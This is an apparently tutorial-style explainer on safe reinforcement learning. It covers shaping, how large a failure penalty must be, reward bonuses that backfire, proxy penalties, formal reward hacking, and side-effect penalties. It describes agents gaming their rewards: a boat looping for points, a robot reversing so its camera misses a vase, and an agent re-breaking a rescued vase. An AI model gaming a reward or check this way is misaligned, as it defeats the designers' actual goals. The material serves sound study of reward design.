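Shaping affects the order in which an agent tries actions. If the designer could set each state's potential to its true optimal value, the shaped value of every state would be zero, and the agent could find the best action by looking one step ahead. Nobody has those values beforehand, but a rough guess can help a good deal. In one of the 1999 experiments, a robot crossed a grid on which each move succeeded 80% of the time. The researchers used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential, and reported that this substantially reduced learning time.

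*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several standard algorithms, a learner that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The two learners also behave identically under a broad class of action-selection methods. This kind of shaping therefore amounts to a set of initial estimates of how good each state is, all of which the learner can revise with experience.

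In the earlier example with a potential of −100 beside the vase, the robot starts training by giving that square a very low value. It mostly takes the long route, so it breaks few vases. If it keeps exploring, it occasionally visits the square, learns that the next step cancels the penalty, and switches to the short route, so breakages rise. A designer who stopped training early might credit the shaping for the robot's safety, but the robot was safe only because it hadn't finished learning, and more training or a better algorithm would make it unsafe.

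Shaping is much more useful where the best policy for the task is already safe. If the robot can fall down a stairwell and lose the parcel, the task reward already favours keeping away from the edge, but the robot may fall many times before it learns this. Low potentials near the stairs can steer early exploration elsewhere without changing the final policy. They don't guarantee an upper limit on the number of falls, and a poorly chosen potential can make learning worse, as Goodall and Belardinelli found on their slippery grid. For the vase, where the dangerous route earns more task reward, the designer needs a penalty that is not cancelled later.

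## Choosing the size of a penalty for failure

If the courier robot receives a penalty of $p$ for breaking a vase, the short route returns $7 - 0.1p$ and the long route still returns 4. The two tie at $p = 30$, and above 30 the robot takes the long route, which is the zero-risk optimum. In general, the penalty has to exceed the riskier policy's extra reward divided by its extra probability of failure, a ratio of $3/0.1 = 30$ here.

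This calculation requires the return and failure probability of every policy worth considering, which nobody has for a car or a robot arm. Researchers have therefore derived thresholds from coarser information, such as the range of the rewards and the time between a fatal mistake and the resulting failure.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates the delay between mistake and failure with a car approaching a pedestrian. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared and has no room to swerve. It needs 25 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, a collision is already unavoidable, and even at full braking it will happen in about 1.4 seconds.

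The safe set contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. States from which failure is inevitable are outside it, and we can call them lost. The car 20 metres from the pedestrian is in a lost state. A rule that forbids only actions that cause a collision on the next step doesn't keep the car in the safe set, because the car could obey the rule and keep accelerating until every available action caused a collision.

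In a random environment, the definition of the safe set has to account for unlikely outcomes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) defines it as the largest set of non-failure states in which the agent always has at least one action whose possible outcomes all stay in the set. This includes outcomes with a probability of one in a million. The courier's bay is in the safe set because the robot can wait there or take the long route. Driving past the vase is not a safe action because the vase breaks one time in ten.

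Designers can usually list the failure states but not the lost ones, since identifying lost states takes knowledge of how the system moves. If designers have a model, they can find the safe set with a simple method described by Massiani and colleagues. They set the task reward to zero everywhere and give a penalty of 1 for failure. An agent in the safe set can avoid the penalty, so the optimal value there is 0. An agent in a lost state can only delay it, so the optimal value is $-\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the longest possible delay. The states with value 0 make up the safe set, and the values elsewhere show how long the agent can delay failure.

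### A threshold for predictable systems

Massiani and colleagues asked when a penalised reward has the same optimal policies as the zero-risk problem. When it does, they call its value function, which gives the best attainable return from each state, a safe value function. Their proof assumes bounded rewards and a deterministic system, in which each action has exactly one outcome. It also assumes that once the agent is lost, it fails within $T$ steps whatever it does. The agent receives the penalty $p$ once, when it fails, and the run then ends.

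The proof rests on a comparison between the two sides of the safe set's boundary. Leaving the safe set is never worthwhile if

$$R_{\text{leave}} + \gamma \sup_{\text{lost}} V_p \;<\; R_{\text{stay}} + \gamma \inf_{\text{safe}} V.$$

On the left, $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for any action that leads to a lost state, and $\sup V_p$ is the highest value of any lost state under the penalised reward. On the right, $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for any action that keeps the agent in the safe set, and $\inf V$ is the lowest value of any state in the safe set, assuming the agent acts as well as it can without ever failing. The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary, because it compares the best case for leaving the safe set with the worst case for staying in it, even if the two occur in states that are far apart.

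Raising $p$ lowers the left side without limit, because every lost agent eventually pays. The right side doesn't change, because a policy that never fails never pays. So some finite penalty must satisfy the condition, and so must every larger one. In discrete time the condition holds for every $p$ above

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{lost}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - \inf_{\text{safe}} V\right].$$

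The first term in the brackets is the most reward a lost agent can collect before it fails, assuming it earns $R_{\text{lost}}$, the highest reward available outside the safe set, at every step. The second is the most it can gain on the step that takes it out of the safe set, divided by $\gamma$ because that step comes one earlier than the rest. The third is the value the agent gives up by leaving. If staying in the safe set has negative value, $\inf V$ is negative and subtracting it raises the threshold.

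The factor $1/\gamma^T$ offsets the discounting of the penalty during the delay before the agent receives it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is about 1.05 for $T = 5$ and about 152 for $T = 500$. Suppose a robot's rewards range from −1 to 1 per step both inside and outside the safe set, and that from the worst safe state it receives −1 per step forever, so that $\inf V = -100$. If failure follows within 5 steps, the threshold is about 113. If the robot can delay failure for 500 steps, like a satellite in a slowly decaying orbit, the threshold is about 30,600.

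The first term of the formula assumes that a lost agent does best by lasting as long as it can. But if every reward outside the safe set is negative, which is common when a designer gives a negative reward for each step, failing at once may be better. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a robot loses 0.5 per step while safe, for a discounted total of −5 if it stays safe forever. Once lost, it loses 1 per step and can last up to 20 steps before failing. The formula then gives a negative threshold, which implies that any penalty is large enough. But with a tiny penalty, a robot that leaves the safe set and fails immediately loses less than 3 in total, so failing is optimal. Replacing the first term with zero whenever $R_{\text{lost}}$ is negative gives a valid threshold.

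Assuming a finite $T$ also rules out some standard models. One common model of a walking robot contains states from which a fall is unavoidable but takes infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues argue that real robots in such states fall fairly soon, so a finite limit is more realistic than the model. They make the same point about honeybees, which slow down as they approach a surface in such a way that, in theory, they would never land.

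### What drives the threshold up

The formula is hard to evaluate for a real robot, because the designer rarely knows $T$ or the values in the safe set. It is more useful for identifying which choices require a large penalty.

Massiani and colleagues solve one small example exactly. A robot on a shelf loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without losing more. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per second until it hits the floor and breaks, so the example deliberately rewards falling. Crossing the shelf takes 5 seconds and the fall lasts 1 second. They multiply a reward $t$ seconds away by $e^{-t/\tau}$, so $\tau$ is roughly how many seconds ahead count.

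For $\tau = 0.2$, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 59, because discounting removes almost all of a penalty that arrives at the end of the fall. The threshold drops to 4.4 for $\tau = 1$, then rises to 5.4 for $\tau = 10$ because the five seconds of lost reward on the shelf now count almost in full. So a longer horizon lowers the threshold at first, then raises it if the safe behaviour itself loses reward. The length of the fall matters much more. With $\tau = 1$, a 5-second fall raises the threshold to about 295.

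A remedy is to penalise the first sign that failure has become unavoidable. If the penalty applies as soon as the shelf robot leaves the edge, the threshold for $\tau = 1$ falls from 4.4 to about 1. The designer needs to know only one lost state that every fall passes through and that a sensor can detect, rather than the whole safe set.

The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In the second example, a simulated satellite with a small thruster has to reach a target height without crashing or drifting out of radio range, with $\gamma = 0.6$. When it earned 1 for holding still at the target and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough, and the optimal policy was safe even without one. When it was instead rewarded for being near the target height at any speed, a satellite moving too fast to recover could collect reward on its way to failure. The penalty then had to reach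 111, although the reward was never more than 1 per step. With a different reward, which was reduced for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to reach 136. The discount factor of 0.6 accounts for much of the size of these penalties, because a penalty eight steps away keeps less than 2% of its value.

Positive reward terms inside the safe set and negative terms outside it never raise the threshold, though they may change which safe policy is best for the task. The terms that can raise it are positive ones that the agent can still collect after leaving the safe set and negative ones that it can escape by failing. If only a huge penalty keeps the agent safe, the designer should check the task reward for such terms before increasing the penalty further.

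### A bound from the range of rewards

Thomas and colleagues derive a cruder threshold that needs no values at all. Suppose every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and failure follows within $H$ steps of any action that leaves the safe set. After failing, the agent stays in the failure state and loses $C$ at every step for ever. An agent that leaves the safe set can then earn at most

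$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the highest reward for $H$ steps followed by an endless charge. An agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Leaving is always worse if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, the bound on $C$ is about 0.106. The agent receives this penalty at every step from failure onward. If the run instead ends at failure, the single penalty has to be $C/(1-\gamma)$, or about 10.6, so a designer who used 0.106 would set it a hundred times too low.

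This bound is useful because a program can compute it during training. The algorithm by Thomas and colleagues learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates ten steps ahead, and sets $C$ from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. The guarantee then depends on whether ten steps are enough to reach every failure that has become unavoidable, and whether the model predicts those steps accurately. The braking car takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second, so $H$ is at most 25 steps of a tenth of a second.

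### When luck plays a part

Both thresholds assume that each action has one outcome. In a random environment, a careful policy may fail and a reckless one may not, so the penalty has to be large enough for the difference in their probabilities of failure to outweigh any gain in reward from recklessness. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to this case. An action counts as safe if the agent can afterwards keep its probability of failure below some level $\epsilon$. After any other action, failure occurs within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, whatever the agent does. Part of their threshold has $q\gamma^H - \epsilon$ in the denominator, so the argument only works if $q\gamma^H$ is larger than $\epsilon$. They also remark that $q$ can't exceed $\epsilon$, which would generally leave no threshold. The remark is right if some action's risk lies exactly on the borderline. If there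 is a clear gap between safe and risky actions, $q$ can be much larger than $\epsilon$ and the argument works.

The theory in *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) centres on the size of this gap. The paper considers undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. It calls a policy safe if, from every state, the policy has the lowest possible probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that probability isn't zero. The paper's Minmax penalty depends on two properties of the environment.

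The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. The controllability is meant to capture how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For any two policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and record that difference. The controllability, written $K$ here to keep it apart from the charge above, is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be below

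$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\Big\}.$$

The second expression follows the same reasoning as the courier example. Over a run, a riskier policy can earn at most about $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ more than a safe one, and from some state its risk of failure is at least $K$ higher. A penalty above $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D/K$ therefore lowers the riskier policy's return by more than it can gain. The courier's exact threshold was the actual difference in reward divided by the actual difference in risk, while the Minmax penalty uses the worst case for both.

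The literal definition of controllability gives zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, and the formula then divides by zero. This happens often, as with the courier's long route and waiting, which both have zero risk. The paper's example avoids this by counting only policies that differ in a relevant way. If we do the same for the courier, the smallest difference in risk is 0.1, the longest run is 20 steps and the rewards per step range from −1 to 9. These numbers would give a penalty of $10 \times 20 / 0.1 = 2000$, although the formula doesn't strictly apply because the run continues after the vase breaks. Any penalty above 30 is enough.

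### The chain example and a claim that fails

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the theory with a chain of four states. The agent starts in $s_0$ and receives a reward of $-1$ for every move. One action leads towards $s_2$, from which the agent can reach the goal $s_3$, and the other leads to the unsafe state $s_1$. With probability $p$, a move fails, and the agent either lands in the state it did not choose or stays in $s_2$ for another step.

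If moves never go wrong, reaching the goal takes two moves and gives a return of −2, while entering the unsafe state takes one move. If that one move gets only the usual reward of −1, the optimal policy is to enter the unsafe state, because this ends the run sooner. Reaching the goal becomes optimal when the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2. The Minmax penalty is 2 here, since $D = 2$, $K = 1$ and the rewards range from −1 to 0, so it matches this threshold exactly.

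The paper's main theorem has two parts. The useful part is that any penalty larger than the Minmax value makes the optimal policy safe for all task rewards. The other part, that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards, can't be right. Suppose the agent in the chain earns 10 for its final move into the goal, and moves never go wrong. Going to the goal then returns 9 and entering the unsafe state still returns −1, so the usual penalty of 1 is enough to make the optimal policy safe. But the Minmax penalty for this task is $11 \times 2 = 22$, so the theorem implies that every penalty below 22 would make the optimal policy unsafe.

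The claim also fails for the original chain once moves can go wrong. With $p = 0.4$, heading for the goal ends safely with probability 0.6 and the other action does so with probability 0.4, so $K = 0.2$ and the Minmax penalty is $2/0.2 = 10$. Computing both returns shows that a penalty above about 2.7 is enough. The paper's experiments are consistent with this, since a penalty of $1/K$, half the Minmax penalty in this case, also produced safe policies when $p$ was close to 0.5.

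Later versions dropped the exact formula. In *ROSARL*, a conference poster with the same title, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task reward. A smaller penalty fails for some tasks but can be enough for others. They use diameter and controllability to bound the Minmax penalty from below and above, and prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

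### Learning the penalty during training

Computing diameter and controllability would require knowing how every policy behaves, so the 2023 paper replaces both with quantities that the agent already tracks. The program records the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, along with the lowest and highest values that the agent has estimated for any state. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with

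$$\min\big(R_{\min},\; V_{\min} - V_{\max}\big).$$

The difference $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$ is meant to stand in for $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$, the most that a run could gain. Controllability is treated as always 1, which is reasonable if every move has one outcome and the agent can reach a safe goal. In random environments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on feedback instead. Each accident lowers the value estimates for nearby states, which lowers $V_{\min}$ and so raises the next penalty. This process is not guaranteed to stop at the right penalty.

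For the courier, the state one step before delivery has a value of 9, and a robot that wanders for all 20 steps gets a return of −20. A learner that had estimated both values would set the penalty for a broken vase at about 29. This is close to the 30 needed, so whether the robot learns to take the long route could depend on how badly it wandered early in training.

They tested the method on a small grid where the agent started next to lava and had to walk round a wall to a goal. When they made its moves more random, the learned penalty rose, as it should. The agent also fell into the lava more often, though some of that increase was unavoidable because it started so close. The method also had fewer failures than constrained learners on modified tasks from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents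 the latest version, in which the penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. This penalty is best treated as a well-motivated first guess.

### When the safer route also carries risk

All these thresholds ensure that the optimal policy is as safe as possible. The designer wants this only if the safest policy is also useful. Suppose the courier moves to a building where the long route passes a second vase, which the robot breaks one time in a hundred. With a penalty $p$, the short route returns $7 - 0.1p$, the long route returns $4 - 0.01p$, and waiting returns 0.

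| Penalty | Short route | Long route | Waiting | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3.8 | 0 | Short route |
| 50 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | Long route |
| 200 | −13 | 2 | 0 | Long route |
| 500 | −43 | −1 | 0 | Waiting |

The long route becomes better than the short one when the penalty exceeds $3/0.09$, or about 33, and worse than waiting when the penalty exceeds $4/0.01 = 400$. Above 400, the robot never leaves its bay. This is the zero-risk optimum, consistent with the theory, because waiting is the only policy that never breaks a vase. But the designer wanted the parcels delivered and would have accepted one broken vase in a hundred trips.

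The gap between 33 and 400 is fairly wide, so a designer who guessed 100 would be fine. But it narrows quickly as the long route gets riskier. If the robot broke the vase on 6% of its long trips, the long route would need a penalty above 75 to beat the short one and below about 67 to beat waiting, so no penalty would make the robot take the long route. It would switch directly from the short route to waiting at a penalty of 70.

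Automatic methods don't avoid this problem. In the building with the 1% risk, the smallest difference in risk between two behaviours is 0.01, so the Minmax formula would give a penalty of 20,000 and the robot would wait. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse and that breaking a vase is less serious than hurting a child. They suggest scaling the penalty down for milder failures. The scale then has to come from how bad the failure is, so setting the penalty means judging how much reward to give up to avoid breaking the vase.

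In some environments every policy carries some risk, even waiting. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalties would harm performance there, and they recommend a limit on risk instead. A fixed penalty generally can't reproduce the effect of such a limit, because the best policy under the limit may have to randomise.

### Why a penalty can still be too large

Where a useful zero-risk policy exists, as in the original courier example, the penalty has no upper limit in theory. The long route returns 4 whether the penalty for a broken vase is 31 or a million, since the robot never breaks one. This assumes the robot has finished learning and follows its policy exactly.

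During training, a large penalty can stop the robot from learning the optimal policy. Most learners occasionally take random actions, and some evaluate a policy by the returns they get with those actions included. Suppose the random actions make the robot break the vase on one in 200 of its attempts at the long route. Its average return on that route is then $4 - p/200$, which drops below 0 once $p$ passes 800. With a penalty of 1000 the robot learns to wait, even though the long route is optimal and would be safe without the random actions. A designer can reduce this effect by having the robot explore less as training goes on, but this only helps if the robot is still leaving its bay by then.

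Large penalties also make state values harder to estimate, because a neural network has to fit the penalty and the ordinary rewards with the same weights. With a penalty of 10,000, an error of 0.1% of the range is about 10, more than twice the difference in return between the long route and waiting. Massiani and colleagues also point out that their proof treats the values inside and outside the safe set as independent, so lowering one doesn't change the other. But a network generalises between similar states, so a very low value for a lost state can drag down the estimates for nearby safe states. They leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees a safe and optimal policy with a network.

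Experiments are consistent with this. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties of up to 5 in the lava grid and found that the agent learned more slowly with the larger ones and remained unsafe with the smallest. When Thomas and colleagues raised $C$ by hand for simulated running robots, the robots failed substantially less often during training but took longer to earn reward. A designer who mainly cares about accidents during training may find the slower learning acceptable, in which case a penalty well above the threshold makes sense.

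Otherwise, Massiani and colleagues suggest aiming for the smallest penalty that is large enough. The formulas above usually give a larger one, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, because they combine the worst-case reward with the worst-case state. It is usually better to start with a rough estimate of the extra reward from the riskiest tempting behaviour, divided by that behaviour's extra probability of failure. The designer can double the result for safety and then check that the agent still does the task.

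## Bonuses and penalties that reward the wrong behaviour

The thresholds for failure penalties apply when the designer penalises the failure itself and only has to choose the right size of penalty. Many safety terms reward or penalise something else, such as time spent in a safe place, movement, or closeness to an obstacle. Making such a term larger often makes matters worse, because the agent can earn the bonus or avoid the penalty without becoming any safer.

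### Bonuses the agent can collect again and again

In a classic case, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained it to keep its balance and reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so by circling it could collect a reward on part of every lap for as long as the run lasted.

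An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a similar loop. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes how the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets just as they reappeared, while repeatedly catching fire. Google DeepMind (2020) presents the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score rather than a term added to a sound reward, but the loop earns reward for the same reason.

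Suppose the courier's designer wants the robot out of people's way and gives it a reward of 0.5 for each step it spends in the bay. Waiting for all 20 steps returns 10, compared with 7 for delivering straight away. The robot can do better still by waiting for 17 steps and then taking the short route to deliver at the last possible moment, which returns 8.5 + 7 = 15.5. It still makes the delivery and breaks as many vases as before, so the change wouldn't show up in the number of deliveries or breakages. Even a tiny bonus has this effect, because without discounting, delaying the delivery doesn't reduce the reward for it. If the bonus exceeds 7/3 per step, the robot never delivers.

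Potential-based shaping prevents such loops because the agent loses the reward it gained for approaching the goal when it moves away again. Another fix is to give each bonus only once. The agent in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) moves between street panoramas and reaches its goal when it comes within 100 metres. Bonuses begin at 200 metres and grow as it gets closer. To stop the agent from circling the goal to collect them, the program gives a bonus only once per panorama, and only if the agent is getting closer. The paper acknowledges that a longer path can still earn slightly more, though the amount depends on the street layout. On a straight approach with a panorama every 10 metres, the bonuses add up to 4.5 times the goal reward, while a slanting route that gets only 5 metres closer per panorama would earn 9.5 times the goal reward. The paper's reported results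 count only the rewards for reaching the goal, so the bonuses can't inflate them.

Giving each bonus only once also makes the reward depend on which bonuses the agent has already collected. If the agent can't observe this, the same position sometimes earns a bonus and sometimes doesn't, and the problem is no longer Markov from its point of view.

A third option is to give a higher reward per step at the destination than anywhere on the way. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) rewards a robot at every step for driving and for staying on the trail, but gives it more per step for standing still in the final zone than it can get while driving. Because each run also lasts a fixed time, arriving earlier always raises the return, so the robot has no incentive to delay.

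Suppose the courier robot stops earning the bay bonus at delivery and then earns 1 for each remaining step. Each step of delay now gains it 0.5 and loses it 1, so it leaves at once. The drawback is that speed becomes more valuable. The short route returns 7 + 17 = 24 and the long route 4 + 14 = 18, so the gap doubles from 3 to 6. A penalty for breaking the vase would have to exceed 60 instead of 30.

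### Standing still

A penalty on movement makes waiting more attractive, as with the courier that stopped delivering once each step of travel carried an extra penalty of 7/3. Penalties for accidents can have the same effect in a trained agent. The documentation of Learn-to-Race, a simulated racing environment, describes an agent that trained on one track and then had 60 minutes to explore another. It learned to stop in the middle of the track to avoid the penalty for going out of bounds. This was probably a failure of learning, since an agent that trained on the second track from the start could usually complete laps in under two minutes.

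Designers often respond by discouraging delay. *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets a maximum time for a car to reach its target, to avoid overly cautious driving, and adds a reward for speed. Among the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, one penalises a car for hesitating at a stop sign when it has the right of way. A time limit alone may have no effect. The courier already has a limit of 20 steps, and it can wait until they run out without penalty.

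A penalty for leaving the parcel undelivered helps. In the building where the long route breaks a vase on 6% of trips, no breakage penalty could make the robot take that route. With a breakage penalty of 100, the short route returns −3, the long route −2 and waiting 0. If the penalty for an undelivered parcel is more than 2, the long route becomes the best choice. This penalty applies only to waiting, so the long route keeps the advantage over the short one that the breakage penalty gave it.

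A charge on waiting can't repair a safety term that ranks the short and long routes wrongly. With a travel charge of 3 per step and no breakage penalty, the short route still beats the long one, so adding a charge on waiting just sends the robot back past the vase. The charge also gives the robot an incentive to go out on days when it should stay in. With a breakage penalty of 100 and a charge of 5 for an undelivered parcel, the robot would set out on the long route whenever its chance of breaking a vase there was below 9%. The designer has to decide whether a delivery is worth that risk.

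### Ending the run early

An agent that loses reward at every step gains by ending the run sooner. This is why failing was still the best policy in the previous section's chain example when the failure penalty was small.

A safety term can create this incentive where none existed. Suppose delivery ends the courier's run, and the designer charges 5 for every step before that because the robot is a hazard while it is out. Suppose also that driving into a stairwell next to the bay takes one step, wrecks the robot and ends the run. The short route now returns −8, the long route −26, waiting −100 and the stairwell −6. Any charge above 4 per step makes the stairwell optimal. As with the travel charge, the learning curves would look like success, but a plot of run length would show the problem, because runs would shrink to a single step.

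One fix is to penalise a failed run for all the steps it avoided. Here that would subtract another 19 × 5 = 95 from the stairwell's return, bringing it to −101, slightly below the return for waiting. However, such a large penalty makes learning harder. Continuing the run after the failure, with the same penalty at each step, has the same effect on the optimal policy but wastes training time on a wrecked robot.

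Designers can also reward the agent for each step it survives. The robot in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* receives a reward for every step on the trail, and the run ends if it enters a forbidden zone, so it loses any later rewards if it crashes. Because an agent can collect a survival bonus repeatedly, it has a reason to delay reaching the goal if arriving also ends the run. The bicycle robot has no such reason, because it continues to collect the survival reward after it arrives.

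### Penalties on a stand-in for harm

Harm is often rare or hard to detect, so designers penalise something that usually goes with it. In the driving papers, Knox and colleagues found penalties for drifting sideways, getting close to other vehicles and, in one case, having the turn signal on. A car can avoid the turn-signal penalty by turning without signalling.

Suppose the courier's designer can't detect broken vases and instead subtracts 5 from the reward whenever the robot's front camera detects a vase within a metre. The return for the short route falls to 2 while the long route's stays at 4, so the long route is now the better of the two, as intended. However, the robot can also reverse past the vase in 4 steps, for a return of 6. Its camera then faces away from the direction of travel, and it breaks the vase three times in ten. Nobody would have worried about reversing before the penalty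 was added, since it was slower and more dangerous than driving forwards. The penalty makes reversing optimal, and breakages triple.

The designer could instead penalise the robot for breaking a vase, or measure the distance with an overhead camera that the robot can't turn away from. Penalising breakage would make the robot learn more slowly, because even the short route breaks a vase only one time in ten. An overhead camera costs money and works only where someone has installed it. Hao's proximity penalty for the robot arm also stood in for collisions, but a simulator computed the true distance to each pillar, so the arm could reduce the penalty only by keeping away.

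### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The general name for these failures is reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use it for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance under the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

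$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

$J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the true reward and the proxy. The rewards are hackable if one policy has a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy return can't reduce the true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding all rooms equally can also make a proxy hackable when some rooms matter more than others.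 If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These examples consider only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are allowed, so that the robot can randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

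The courier shows why. Suppose a vase is really worth 50, and the designer sets the penalty at 40.

| Behaviour | True return | Return with a penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 4 | 4 |
| Long route on 60% of runs, otherwise waiting | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Short route | 2 | 3 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |

The order of the policies is the same in both columns until the mixed policy is included. The short route's value lies between those of the long route and waiting in both columns, but its relative position differs. Some mixture of the long route and waiting will therefore always rank above the short route in one column and below it in the other.

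The proof for policies that can be chosen at random before each run generalises this. If the rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixtures of these two cover every return from the lowest to the highest, so any other policy has the same true return as one mixture and the same proxy return as one mixture. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them has a higher return than the policy on one reward and a lower return on the other, which makes the pair hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike. A longer argument covers policies that randomise separately in each state.

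The result still holds if we consider only the policies within a small distance of the best return, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still contain small adjustments of the action probabilities in every direction. For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, as long as the set contains policies that behave differently. For the courier's three basic behaviours, a penalty of exactly 30 gives such a proxy. It ties the two routes at 4, so it never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one. But it also leaves the short route among the optimal policies, so an unhackable proxy isn't necessarily safe.

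Conversely, the penalty of 40 is hackable, but its optimal policy is exactly the right one. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They report that Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings in 2022, and that optimisation led to hacking in five. The true reward can rise with the proxy for a while and then collapse, so a good result early in training is weak evidence that a proxy is harmless.

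### Penalising side effects in general

The penalties so far require the designer to name the harm in advance. A robot that has learned to spare vases may still scratch the floor. Side-effect penalties instead charge the agent for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

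$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

The deviation measure $d$ gives the size of the difference from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The weight should be high enough that a robot walks round a vase to cross a room, but low enough that a cooking robot still breaks eggs for an omelette.

A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline, the obvious choice, also counts changes that happen without the agent's help. In a small grid environment called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. Eating the dish is irreversible and moves the world away from its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by removing the dish. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent prevents a change it didn't cause.

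The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal isn't a deviation, but the agent's successful work now counts as one. In the Vase environment, a belt carries a vase towards its destruction and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. Its best policy can be to take the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing its own work in this way to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

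The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. The penalty for rescuing the vase applies only once, when the agent earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so breaking it does not reduce the penalty.

### Measuring the deviation

A simple measure is unreachability, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as return is impossible, so an agent that has to break one thing gets no further penalty for breaking more. In the Box environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner is quicker, but nobody can get it out again. Pushing it sideways leaves it movable, but the agent ends up on the other side and can't restore the exact starting position. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 in both cases.

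Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states the agent might want to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can reach $x$ from $s$ with certainty, 0 if it can't reach $x$, and between 0 and 1 if success is uncertain or the designer discounts distant states. Once a box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, so the penalty is higher.

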